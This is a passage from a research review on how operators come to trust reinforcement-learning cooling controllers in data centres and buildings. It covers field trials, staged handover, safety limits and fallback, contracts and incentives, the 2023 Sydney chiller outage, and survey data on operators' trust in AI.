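The most detailed account of how people work with a learned cooling controller in a live plant comes from outside data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, to test a system called BCOOLER at a university chiller plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand varies more in such buildings than in a Google data centre, but mistakes are less serious, because overheating makes a shop uncomfortable but may shut down a server room.

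BCOOLER and Trane's conventional rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues then compared hours with similar weather and load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept to the limits on temperatures and flows about as well as the conventional rules did. It saved least in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were already running close to full capacity and there was little left to optimise. A facility operator also faces the most risk in those conditions, so the case for using the software is weakest then.

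Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements, such as water temperature. The software took the average prediction, μ, and the spread between the ten networks, σ, and kept a combination only if:

μ + σ ≤ u

Here u is the upper limit for a measurement. Suppose chilled water must not exceed 7.2°C and the networks predict 7.0°C on average. With a spread of 0.1°C, the sum is 7.1°C and the combination passes. With a spread of 0.3°C, the sum is 7.3°C and the software rejects the combination, even though the average prediction is within the limit.

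From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. But 5% of the time it tried a promising combination whose prediction was less certain, to learn from the result. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. A facility operator who did not know this could take them for mistakes, so a label on the display would help.

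An early version of the model predicted energy use well, but its predictions did not depend on the cooling settings, so it would have been useless for choosing them. Normal accuracy checks missed this fault because the conventional rules had rarely varied the settings, and the model could predict well from the weather and the load alone. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what cooling engineers expected. They made these tests the main basis for deciding whether to release a new version. Facility operators could ask a vendor for the same kind of test, because they know how power use should change when a second chiller starts under a light load, even if they cannot follow a neural network.

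Handing control to the software was harder than taking it back. Conventional rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after a building management system operator turned a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a measurement broke a limit by more than an agreed amount, or if the software could find no permitted action. The researchers or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, without proving that anything was wrong. Someone at Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

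*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments. That is fair, because three months at each site is too short to show whether staff would keep the system for years. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's.

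### Live deployments since 2024

Advice was still the most common arrangement in 2024, and Smolaks and colleagues found that many organisations were worried about letting software act alone. They describe two start-ups with opposite approaches. Coolgradient, a Dutch company whose software was in use at 18 Digital Realty data centres, only makes recommendations, and people adjust the chillers, valves and fans. Phaidra, founded by former Google DeepMind engineers, sells direct control. Coolgradient's customers keep every decision, but they also keep the manual work that Google's operators disliked. That work may be tolerable if the advice changes once a week but not if it changes every few minutes.

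A site may also turn down direct control for reasons unrelated to trust. Smolaks and colleagues advise that the most autonomous tools suit modern sites that have already made the ordinary energy savings, such as those with a PUE below 1.3. Other sites can save energy more cheaply, without cleaning up years of data or hiring data scientists. Counting the sites that have not adopted direct control would therefore overstate how many distrust it.

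Results from production data centres are starting to appear. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which a system trained on existing records saved 14 to 21% of energy in a working data centre. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it does not show how staff supervised the system or how often they intervened. Engineers generally assume what operators think. For example, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) states that operators of a very large supercomputer would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. That may well be true, but the claim is part of an argument for a different design and is not based on asking any operators.

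The Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (October 2025) described cooling as leading the industry towards unstaffed sites, and trust as the remaining challenge despite a good operating record. It compared the situation to commercial aviation, which became safe some time before the public believed it was. The comparison only partly fits, because airlines could point to independent accident investigations, whereas data centre operators who want to check a cooling optimiser's record mostly have to ask the company that sells it.

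### Introducing control in stages

Vendors and researchers broadly agree that a site should hand over control gradually. The stages below combine several of their plans.

| Stage | Who changes the settings | What staff can check | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Conventional rules | Whether the software's proposals look sensible | What would have happened if the plant had followed them |
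| Advising | A facility operator | The results of the advice they accept | How the software performs when nobody filters its decisions |
| Direct control within tight limits | The software | Ordinary running and the handover to fallback control | How it behaves close to the real limits |
| Direct control within wider limits | The software | Running with less spare capacity | How it copes with faults that have not happened yet |

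*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes a long preparation for control software. Developers would train the software in simulation and test it with real control hardware. It would then run in "shadow mode" at a live site, receiving real readings and recording what it would have done while the existing system kept control. The paper says shadow mode would let operators verify the software's performance without any risk.

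Shadow mode is safe for the plant, but it cannot verify the savings the software predicts. If the software proposes 15°C while the conventional rules hold 13°C, staff can spot an absurd proposal or one that breaks a limit, but they cannot see what 15°C would have done. The software does not learn much either. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules as from BCOOLER's own control, but they got a better model by training on BCOOLER's data alone, because the conventional data covered so few different settings.

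Advice gives staff real results, but acting on it takes the kind of work that wore out Google's operators. A site could limit this work by asking for advice on only a few slow-changing settings, or only for a fixed period that everyone knows about.

Phaidra gives the most specific account of the later stages. Its *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024) is a diary by a fictional data-centre operator, whose entries, Phaidra says, echo conversations with people in the industry. It is marketing, so the operator's growing enthusiasm is not evidence, but it shows how the vendor expects the introduction of its software to go. Staff first repair and calibrate their sensors. For the first few months of direct control, the software works within limits much tighter than the tenant's service-level agreement. If the agreement allows 27°C, for example, the software might have to stay below 24°C. Staff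 relax the limits once the plant has run stably for some months.

A few stable months are a weak reason to relax restrictions on autonomous control if the weather was mild and nothing broke. It would make more sense to wait for events such as a hot week, the loss of a pump and a broken network connection, and to stage the last two if they do not occur.

The diary also suggests that new buildings could start with fewer limits on the software. Engineers run a new cooling plant through many unusual conditions before it opens, and the software may learn more from a few weeks of this testing than from a year of steady running. However, the shift team has had no time to learn where the software is weak, so the team may need tight limits more than one that knows its plant.

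### Whether limits can replace trust in the model

Engineers often reply to doubts about learned control by pointing to the limits placed on the software. Phaidra's fictional operator is reassured that the software always follows the rules it is given and that the conventional controls check every change. Gamble and Gao likewise write that operators keep full control of the operating boundaries. If the software can only choose settings that staff have already approved, and the conventional controls take over when anything goes wrong, then a bad model should at worst waste some energy, and nobody would need to trust it.

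A facility operator needs no knowledge of neural networks to confirm that BCOOLER will stay within some of its limits. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, it could set a chiller's water temperature only between about 4 and 11°C. It ruled out any setting that broke such limits before evaluating the rest, so it could not recommend 15°C however wrong its predictions were.

But the operator cares about results, and the software controls only settings. BCOOLER could guarantee that it would stay within its 59 limits on actions, but not its 24 limits on measurements such as temperatures. The software has to predict whether a setting will keep the water cool enough 15 minutes from now, which depends on the weather, the load and the machines. The protection from those 24 limits therefore depended on the model's accuracy. Automatic failover helps, but it acts only after a measurement has exceeded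 its limit.

The limits also have to be complete, and people find them hard to write down. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Luo and colleagues spent a long time correcting the managers' list with Trane. They found that some limits contradicted each other when BCOOLER had no permitted action, and that others were too strict when the conventional rules took actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. A missing limit goes unnoticed until the software does something that the limit should have prevented.

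An optimiser also makes limits matter more. Operators who overcool a room may never come near its official maximum, so an inaccurate maximum does no harm. Phaidra's diary describes the software moving towards the edges of its permitted range, because the most efficient settings are usually there. A limit that the room once stayed well within becomes a normal operating condition. Facility operators who copy the figures from a service-level agreement into the software therefore lose the unwritten margin they used to keep.

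Luo and colleagues also found sensors that had drifted, and readings that were missing, stuck, physically impossible or in the wrong units. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read about 1°C higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The 7.2°C limit applied to the main sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3°C, which brought the main reading to exactly 7.2°C. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was faulty, the water was really at 8.3°C while every check showed the plant within its limit. A second layer of verification would not have caught this if it used the same sensor.

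Fallback control is also risky, because it takes over the plant in whatever state the software left it. When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers, they discarded the first two hours of data after each switch so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. Two hours is a long time after a pump failure. The old rules may also be out of date if nobody has adjusted them since the software arrived, and the operators who supervise them may be out of practice.

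Hard limits and fallback control reduce how much an operator has to trust the learned model, most effectively when the limits are tight. Tight limits also make the saving smaller, which Google accepted in 2018. Widening them to save more means the operator again needs confidence in the model's predictions. The operator also depends on the limits, the sensors and the handover from the first day, but a facility team can check these itself. It can compare a sensor with a separate thermometer, ask its most experienced engineers which situations the limits don't cover, and switch the software off on a hot afternoon under full load to see whether the old rules still keep the data centre cool.

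## Incentives, contracts and blame inside data centres

A facility team can conclude that the software works and still leave it off. The company may not keep the money it saves, or a contract may rule out the warmer air that produces the saving. The engineer who switches it on may also expect to take the blame for any problem that follows. Most research on these pressures is about why data centres are slow to adopt energy-saving equipment. Vendors sell autonomous cooling mainly as a way to save energy, so the same pressures probably affect its adoption, but this is an inference.

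### Sixteen interviews about energy efficiency

Newkirk, Hanus and Payne (2024), in *Expert and operator perspectives on barriers to energy efficiency in data centers*, interviewed nine people who own or operate data centres and seven experts who study, advise or supply them. In June 2022 they began emailing 18 people from their professional networks, which included a training programme for data-centre energy practitioners, and they asked participants to suggest others. Each interview lasted about an hour.

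The job titles of the nine "operators" include chief information officer, chief executive, sales engineer and critical facilities engineer, so only some of them run cooling plant. Newkirk and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study probably work at better-managed sites and care more about efficiency than most.

Participants chose the performance measures that mattered at their sites and ranked them, with 1 as the most important. All nine operators chose energy performance and gave it an average rank of 2.33. Seven chose uptime and reliability; six ranked it first and one ranked it second, for an average of 1.14. The experts ranked energy slightly ahead of reliability, at 2.29 against 2.57. These groups are too small to establish a general difference between experts and operators. But most operators who chose reliability ranked it first even though the researchers had recruited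 through energy-efficiency networks, which should have favoured energy.

A larger US study, *Data Center Energy Efficiency Investments* (Klemick, Kopits and Wolverton, 2017), reached similar conclusions about what holds companies back, using focus groups and interviews with data-centre managers. The most common obstacles were split incentives (one party pays for an improvement and another benefits), uncertainty about how new technology would perform, and the risk to uptime. The researchers judged that these obstacles had moderately slowed investment at many firms, so incentives slow adoption but seldom prevent it.

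### Who keeps the saving

A simple calculation shows how the same optimiser can be a good bargain for one company and a bad one for another. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a site spends $2 million a year on cooling, the optimiser would save 10% of that, and an outage would cost $1 million. The company breaks even when:

saving it keeps = added yearly chance of an outage × cost of an outage

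If the company keeps the whole $200,000, it breaks even on average when the software adds 20 percentage points to the annual risk of an outage, for example by raising it from 5% to 25%. Few engineers would expect a competent optimiser to add that much risk.

*Organizational and psychological measures for data center energy efficiency* (Hanus, Newkirk and Stratton, 2023), a review of 86 sources, describes "cost-plus" colocation contracts, under which the company charges tenants its operating costs, including cooling, plus a percentage. A company paid this way loses revenue whenever it saves energy.

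| Arrangement | What the company gains from a $200,000 saving | Added yearly outage risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| In-house site that pays its own bill | $200,000 | 20 percentage points |
| Colocation site that shares the saving equally with tenants | $100,000 | 10 percentage points |
| Colocation site whose tenants pay for cooling at cost | Nothing | Zero |
| Colocation site that charges cost plus 10% | A loss of $20,000 | The risk would have to fall by 2 percentage points |

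In the third row, the company has no financial reason to accept extra risk, however good its engineers think the software is. A colocation participant interviewed by Newkirk and colleagues made the same argument about a much simpler improvement, saying that the company had no reason to spend $10,000 on better floor tiles if it would never get the money back, except to make a customer slightly happier.

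The calculation assumes that the company bears the full cost of an outage and cares only about the average result. It also treats the software only as a source of risk, although an optimiser that detects a failing pump early might prevent outages. A colocation company could benefit from fewer outages even if it kept none of the energy saving, so vendors might do better to offer such companies evidence about fault detection.

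That evidence is hard to collect. Suppose a vendor's customers have run its software for a total of 15 site-years without an outage caused by the software. If the true added risk were 20% a year, the chance of such a clean record would be about 3.5% (0.8 multiplied by itself 15 times), so the record is fairly reassuring. But if an outage would cost $10 million, the in-house company breaks even at an added risk of 2% a year, and similar reassurance would take about 150 clean site-years. These calculations assume that the sites are alike.

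Split incentives also exist within companies. Hanus and colleagues describe the most common case, in which the IT department decides how much computing capacity it needs and the facilities department pays the electricity bill. An optimiser would reduce the facilities department's costs, but an outage would interrupt the IT department's services, so IT staff could reasonably object to a plan that facilities staff like. Both experts and operators told Newkirk and colleagues that the two departments worked too separately. Newkirk and colleagues think this does more harm through daily operation and design than through purchasing, because both departments buy equipment in much the same way. Putting both under one manager, as Hanus and colleagues suggest, would at least let the same person see the savings and the risk.

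The engineer on shift keeps none of the saving in any row of the table, so it might matter little to her. The review reports that IT and facilities staff are often judged mainly on reliability. It also cites a study in which executives were more likely to rank energy efficiency second among five possible upgrades, while engineers ranked it last. An engineer whose pay and reputation depend on uptime has a personal break-even point of zero, even if her company would gain $200,000. She therefore has a good reason to leave the optimiser off even if she trusts it completely.

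Few researchers have tested this kind of reasoning on staff. Hanus and colleagues classed 43 of the 86 sources as dealing with technology and only 17 with individual psychology. They concluded that little was known about how the psychology of IT and facilities staff affects efficiency projects.

### Contracts that fix the temperature

A service-level agreement can prevent a harmless change. According to Newkirk and colleagues, colocation contracts typically fix the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers. The figures may be stricter than the equipment needs or industry guidance recommends. If tenants who share a cooling system have different limits, the colocation company has to satisfy the strictest. With limits of 27, 25 and 22°C, for example, it must cool everyone's air to 22°C.

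One colocation company tried to adjust an existing contract to match the manufacturer's guidelines, which would have allowed warmer air. The customer found out and threatened legal action over any deviation, so the contract and the temperature stayed as they were. Another participant said all their customers claimed to want better efficiency but had agreements "that they can sue us for not meeting".

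A contract that limits air temperature can discourage autonomous control without mentioning it. If the air exceeds the limit, the company running the data centre may be in breach even though every server is running normally. Conventional controls can also let the temperature drift, but a company that had recently installed an optimiser would have to explain why it had changed a system that worked. Its lawyers might therefore prefer the old controls regardless of which system holds the temperature better.

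The contract fixes the air temperature but usually leaves the company to decide how to produce it. An optimiser could therefore save energy without tenants' agreement by choosing which chillers and fans to run, though it would save less than one that could also let the air warm up. To save more, the company could offer tenants a share of the savings in return for a wider temperature range. Hanus and colleagues recommend separate electricity meters and transparent prices as the first steps towards aligning the two sides' incentives, because tenants cannot judge such an offer without knowing what their cooling costs.

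### Buying from people they know

Newkirk and colleagues had not planned to ask about vendors, but several participants raised the subject. They bought from a few large manufacturers and stayed with them for years. One organisation with an in-house site changed its main server supplier only every 10 or 12 years, a period that spans several generations of machines. A colocation company used at most half a dozen vendors for any type of equipment and dropped vendors when problems occurred. Its representative had no interest in "some newfangled technology that saves us 2% on power" if it might cause massive outages.

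These relationships were often between individuals. When the in-house organisation last needed small backup power units and racks, it first asked a trusted contact at its main vendor to explain what was on the market. A supplier of data-centre management software said two operators had bought from the salesperson they liked most. That report is second-hand and comes from someone who sells to the industry, but it fits what the buyers said.

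Personal trust makes sense when buyers can't easily test a product, and it gives them somebody to ring when the equipment fails. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a manager can judge the salesperson's benevolence and integrity, which the software lacks, but this doesn't show the software's ability. A good relationship could therefore lead a company to buy a poor optimiser or ignore a good one. The shift engineers affected by the choice may never have met the salesperson.

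Start-ups that sell learned control face a disadvantage here. They could work through a supplier that the site already uses, as Vigilent does with Siemens, or promise help in person, as Vigilent's founder did to reassure the client of the sceptical contractor. Either approach could get the software installed before the shift engineers trusted it.

The interviews were mostly about standard computer equipment, but the in-house participant described the same loyalty to suppliers of cooling and backup power. Hanus and colleagues also cite an earlier study of commercial buildings in which people's trust in their sources of information influenced whether they adopted efficient technology. Neither study covers software that controls the plant. Loyalty might matter even more for such software, because a new controller changes how everyone on shift works, whereas a site can replace a server every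 few years.

### Uptime, blame and skill

Ethnographers have described the daily pressure to avoid outages. In *Cloudwork*, Taylor (2023) reports on visits and interviews at an East London data centre owned by a cloud provider he calls GigaTech. The site employed 26 people, including six technicians who looked after the computers. Contractors serviced the cooling, so the technicians' main job was closer to a system administrator's than to a facility operator's.

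At night, however, they also watched over the plant. A technician on the night shift worked from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., mostly in a control room with screens showing power, cooling and network activity. Every 90 minutes the technician walked round the backup power rooms, the server rooms and the generators outside, partly to check that the generators were still set to "auto mode", in which they could find and fix problems without a person. Taylor remarks on the irony of needing somebody there to check.

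Mike Antin, the operations manager, was always on call and checked the site's service levels on his phone when he was away. Paul Bradford, a technician, called his job stressful because so much depended on nothing going wrong. He tried new equipment on a test rack before connecting it to the main system, partly to avoid calls from worried clients at two in the morning.

Much of this work relied on noticing small things. Bradford had noticed that a server was slightly loose in its rack and was tightening it when Taylor met him. He then trimmed and tidied its cables, because untidy cables are easily damaged, which could cut off a client. Like Fong on his rounds in Singapore, he notices things that sensors would miss. Such skill also gives workers status in their jobs. Antin told Taylor that the digital world would stop without data-centre workers.

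The same workers often hear that human error causes outages and that automation is the remedy. The instructor on a management course that Taylor attended told the class that "the data centre is not a people space".

This makes it important who takes the blame for a failure. Suppose a server room overheats under conventional control. The engineer on duty can show that she followed the site's procedures. But if she had switched on an optimiser the day before, she would have to defend that decision, even if a broken pump caused the overheating. Taylor describes no such case, and as far as his account goes, GigaTech's staff were not using a learned cooling controller. But the risk to the engineer follows from how the industry talks about error, and it resembles Lee and See's explanation of why people hesitate to hand control to a machine.

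Managers can take some of the risk of blame off the shift team. They could decide in writing when the optimiser should run, name the person responsible for that decision, and agree in advance that an engineer who overrides it in good faith will not have to justify the lost savings. Engineers would then have less reason to rely on their own judgement of the software to protect themselves from blame, and managers could more easily find out what they think of it.

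### Staff shortages, jobs and expert status

Data centres are short of staff, so fear of losing work, a common explanation for resistance to automation, may matter less there. Antin said that shortages were driving automation at his company more than efficiency was, because there were "not enough people to do it". Taylor thinks that self-repairing data centres might eventually remove some technicians' jobs, but that they offer relief to overworked teams.

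In *Building trust*, an article for the Uptime Institute, Weinschenk (2024) argues that fear of replacement matters less in data centres than elsewhere because staff are hard to find. That is plausible, but she cites no evidence from data-centre workers. She also recommends training throughout the introduction of AI because many employees will feel insecure even after managers tell them their jobs are safe. A general staff shortage does not guarantee that anyone will have a job at a particular site, or that the job will stay the same.

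Staff shortages can also slow automation. Before an optimiser saves any labour, experienced engineers have to repair sensors, list the plant's limits and compare the software's choices with their own, and these are the people a short-staffed site can least spare. A tired team might welcome the finished system but have no time to introduce it properly. The team might also leave the software on because nobody has time to supervise it.

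Loss of status is a separate concern. Weinschenk suggests that AI tools may threaten the identity of senior employees who are used to being the experts. She again offers no evidence from data centres, though Bainbridge had linked skill to status in process plants, and the contractor who opposed Vigilent's software had professional standing to protect. An engineer with 20 years at a site may be the person colleagues call when a chiller behaves oddly. If software starts choosing the settings, they may call her less often, even if her salary stays the same.

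Managers should be careful with this explanation, because it lets them dismiss a technical objection as wounded pride. The Californian grid controllers had also lost influence to software, and their complaints about it were well founded. Managers can check an objection by asking the engineer which situations worry her and then testing them. Weinschenk advises having trusted team leaders, rather than the vendor, demonstrate new tools to their colleagues. That would let senior staff keep their role as experts, provided they are free to report what the tool does badly.

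A manager at a US federal data centre told Newkirk and colleagues that many people were leaving and that the manager was preparing three or four colleagues to take over the role. When someone like this retires, a site may lose its most confident critic of automatic control and the person who best knows how to run the plant by hand. Acceptance of automation could then rise while the site becomes less able to cope when it fails.

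### The Sydney outage of August 2023

Microsoft had to restart chillers by hand during an outage in Sydney on 30 August 2023. Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away, and the resulting voltage dip shut down chillers at several of the company's data centres. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that quotes Microsoft's final review, reports that some chillers restarted automatically but 13 did not. Staff had to go from building to building and restart those one at a time on the roof.

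By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the cooling loop was so warm that the chillers' own protection prevented them from starting. Those five were among seven chillers serving two server halls, which needed at least four running. As the halls heated up, some equipment shut itself down, and staff then switched off the rest remotely. With less heat to remove, the water cooled enough for the chillers to start.

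| Time after the voltage dip | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 53 minutes | Staff begin switching off the remaining computers in the two halls |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | The chillers are running again |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | Temperatures in the halls are back within limits |
| 6 hours 29 minutes | All the equipment has power again |
| About 14 hours | Most services have recovered |
| More than 4 days | The last services recover |

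iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* quotes Microsoft's preliminary review, which found that, for a site of that size, the night team was "insufficient" to restart the chillers in time. The company temporarily increased the team from three to seven. In the same review, Microsoft also blamed a slow emergency procedure and found that the chillers had failed to send their pumps the signal to start.

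The final review clarified that the figure of three counted only the staff who could reset chillers, and that other people had been on site. It concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers that served the greatest heat load. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data-centre operations in the region, said the restart should have been automatic. Microsoft changed the restart order and the software that manages the chillers.

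The point about restart order is believable. The team had restarted eight chillers before it reached the last five. The two halls needed four of their seven chillers but had at most two running, so making two of those eight restarts there might have saved them. Other halls might then have run short, but the review says that the halls with the heaviest load should have come first.

More staff, a better order for restarting the chillers, or working software could each have prevented the shutdown. A site therefore cannot decide how many people it needs without knowing how its automation fails. Three people may be enough when every chiller restarts automatically, but not when 13 fail to. A company that cuts its night shift because automatic control usually works is also assuming that no failure will involve more machines than the remaining staff can reach in time.

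Outside experts disagreed about the lesson. John Booth, a consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three people is normal for a night shift. He suspected a design flaw, because backup generators should have kept the cooling running, and wanted companies to test how their sites respond to a chiller failure. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute said that any view on whether three or seven people were enough would be a guess without a formal calculation. He added that a realistic drill might have revealed the problem beforehand.

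Hughes concluded that companies should not send people to fix what software could fix. That is sensible for restarting a chiller, which is a well-defined and urgent task. But the people were on the roof because software had failed, and another automated tool hindered the repair. iTnews reports that during the recovery the tool approved out-of-date requests and marked some healthy storage machines as unhealthy.

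The outage did not involve learned control, so it is not evidence for or against an optimiser's decisions. But it does raise the question of how much time an optimiser would leave staff to respond to a failure. If the software saves energy by running warmer water, the water starts closer to the temperature at which the chillers will not restart, so staff have less time. A facility operator who objects to 15°C water may be worried about whether staff could reach the roof in time.

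### Differences between sites and countries

Cloud companies seem to have the strongest reasons to adopt autonomous control. They own both the building and the computers, so they keep the savings, and no tenant's contract fixes the temperature of a room. They can also sometimes move work away from a failing building. A participant from a large cloud provider told Newkirk and colleagues that the company was starting to judge reliability across its network rather than building by building. This would reduce the loss from a failure at one site, so an optimiser could add more risk of failure before the expected loss outweighed its savings.

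That protection was not enough in Sydney. Only one of the region's three zones had failed, but iTnews reports that Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar lost service completely. So many storage machines were off or damaged that every copy of some data was unavailable.

In-house sites keep their savings, but they vary widely, and many are small parts of larger buildings. In interviews by Newkirk and colleagues, operators chose being a small part of a larger building more often than any other basic obstacle to efficiency, but none of the experts chose it. One such site did not have its own chiller zone, so an optimiser probably could not have changed its chilled water without affecting the rest of the building. Purchasing rules also mattered at federal sites, where one operator wanted a product to cost less than $25,000 to avoid a formal procurement process, and another tried to keep whole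 projects under $500,000. At such sites, an optimiser's price could rule it out before anyone considered whether it was safe.

These interviews cannot show how common each attitude is. Of the nine operators, two came from colocation companies, two from in-house or similar sites and five from very large sites. Most of those five ran scientific computing centres, whose managers answer to researchers and governments, and only one came from a cloud company. Google's early use of direct control fits the idea that cloud companies adopt it first, but Google also had its own AI researchers and unusually large amounts of data.

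The evidence for comparing countries is weaker still. Newkirk and colleagues did not compare countries, and Taylor did his fieldwork at a London site. He cites other ethnographic research in Sweden, Finland, Iceland and the US state of Oregon, but much of it is about whether data centres bring local jobs, so it provides little evidence of how staff treat automatic control. The interviews do show a legal difference, as the cloud participant said that several countries do not allow companies to move certain services abroad. Where that rule applies, a company has fewer places to send its work when a building fails, so its engineers have more reason to be cautious, whatever the national culture.

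To show that operators in one country trust automation more than those in another, a study would have to compare people with similar jobs, sites and contracts. A difference in trust between colocation engineers in Singapore and cloud engineers in the United States could come from who pays for the electricity rather than from the country.

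## Surveys of operators' trust in AI, 2022 to 2026

A survey of several hundred operators might show how common an attitude is, which interviews with nine operators cannot do. The best-known survey is the Uptime Institute's annual survey of data-centre owners and operators, which has included questions about AI since at least 2019. Its most quoted result is that trust in AI fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Uptime then replaced the question, and in the newer answers trust depends heavily on the task. Most respondents would let AI analyse alarms, but only about a third would let it control equipment.

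### The fall from 76% to 58%

Until 2024, Uptime asked people whether they would trust AI to make operational decisions in a data centre, assuming it had been "adequately trained with historic data". *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2024* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports three years of answers.

| Year | Yes | No | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 76% | 24% | 502 |
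| 2023 | 64% | 37% | 556 |
| 2024 | 58% | 42% | 557 |

Some articles date the 76% to 2021, including *Why is Trust in AI Falling?* (2024), a blog post from Upsite, which sells cooling software and services. The correct year is 2022, as shown in Uptime's own chart, FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?* (2024) and Kerner's *Data Center Industry Survey Highlights Cost, AI, and Sustainability Challenges* (2024). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2021* (Bizo, Ascierto and colleagues, 2021) reported that nearly half of that year's respondents would trust a trained system. The mistake is understandable because Donnellan and colleagues called the 2024 result the third yearly decline in a row, which implies a first reading in 2021, although the three readings from 2022 to 2024 can show only two declines.

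The figure itself has a larger discrepancy. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2022* originally put trust at 57%, up from 49% in 2021. Comparing that 57% with the 58% for 2024 would suggest that trust had barely changed. Perhaps Uptime later left out people who had answered "don't know". If about 670 people answered in 2022 and a quarter of them were unsure, then 57% of the whole group would be 76% of the 502 who gave an opinion. That matches the later figure, but the explanation is only a guess.

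In 2024, 689 people answered a neighbouring question about the benefits of AI. If the same people saw the question about trust, the 323 who said yes were 47% of them. Trust would then probably still have fallen, but by less, from 57% to 47%. The share saying no would have risen from 18% to 34%, partly because undecided people had made up their minds against AI.

The question was also vague, because an "operational decision" could mean ranking alarms or shutting down a chiller. Respondents had to assume that the training was adequate, which a cautious engineer would want to check.

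### Trust by task

In 2025, Uptime began asking people to select from a list the tasks for which they would allow a trained AI system to make operational decisions. The table compares the first results, in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), with those in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how large the change could plausibly be, allowing for chance.

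| Task | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% | −2 | −7.0 to +3.0 |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% | −5 | −10.2 to +0.2 |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% | 0 | −5.5 to +5.5 |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% | −4 | −9.2 to +1.2 |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% | +3 | −1.6 to +7.6 |
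| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% | +2 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| None of these | 6% | 9% | +3 | +0.1 to +5.9 |

The 2025 answers don't continue the earlier series. The 94% of respondents who did not choose "none" in 2025 include anyone who would let AI draft a document but do nothing else, so the figure does not show that trust rose from 58% to 94%. Far fewer people accepted equipment control in 2025 than said yes in 2024, so many of those who said yes may have been thinking of alarms or maintenance.

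Respondents' trust in AI varies much more between tasks than between years. In 2026, the share who trusted AI to analyse alarms was 40 percentage points higher than the share who trusted it to control equipment. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, respondents accept far more automation in analysing information than in carrying out actions.

The figure for equipment control may understate support for the software that vendors sell. Donnellan and colleagues describe this task as choosing setpoints within predefined ranges, but the answer option in their chart mentions only control of equipment, with setpoints as an example. People who imagined software without limits may have rejected control that they would accept with tight safety constraints. There is also no option for advisory mode, so we cannot tell how many of the 69% who did not choose equipment control would let software recommend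 a setpoint.

"Configuration changes" is the most hypothetical option. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, took it to mean fully automatic configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. He knew of no product that did this, but named Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics for equipment control.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Even if opinion in the industry stayed the same, two surveys would give slightly different percentages because different people answered. Statisticians estimate the size of this effect with a standard error. For the difference between two percentages from separate random samples, it is:

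standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. For equipment control, the shares are 0.35 and 0.31, with 630 and 613 answers. The standard error is √(0.000361 + 0.000349), or about 0.027. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±5.2 percentage points around the four-point fall. The 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1, so the survey is not enough to show that support for equipment control fell.

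Only the rise in people who chose "none" has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so by a tenth of a percentage point. Rounding could explain this, because the interval would include zero if the unrounded shares were 6.4% and 8.6%. With seven comparisons in the table, one interval could also easily exclude zero by chance. The interval for the fall in predictive maintenance nearly excludes zero, so that change would be worth watching in 2027.

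Donnellan and colleagues reported in 2026 that trust had fallen over a year for three of six tasks, risen for two and stayed the same for one. They described this as a decline across most uses, but it would be fairer to say that opinion barely changed.

The earlier decline is harder to attribute to chance. If we take the published figures at face value, the fall from 76% to 64% has an interval of about 7 to 17 points. The next fall, from 64% to 58%, is less certain, with an interval from just above zero to about 12 points.

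### Who answers the survey

All these calculations assume random samples, but Uptime's respondents are volunteers. The methodology notes give neither a response rate nor the number of respondents who return from one year to the next. Comparisons between years would be more precise than the formula suggests if many respondents returned, but less reliable if the mix of volunteers changed.

One known change in the sample is the share of respondents from North America and Europe, which rose from 43% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. This could affect the results, since Uptime Institute (2023) found that North American operators answered questions about AI significantly differently from operators elsewhere. But the effect on overall support cannot exceed the change in share multiplied by the difference in support between the two groups of regions. For the nine-point change to lower support for equipment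 control by four points, that difference would have to be about 44 points, which is unlikely.

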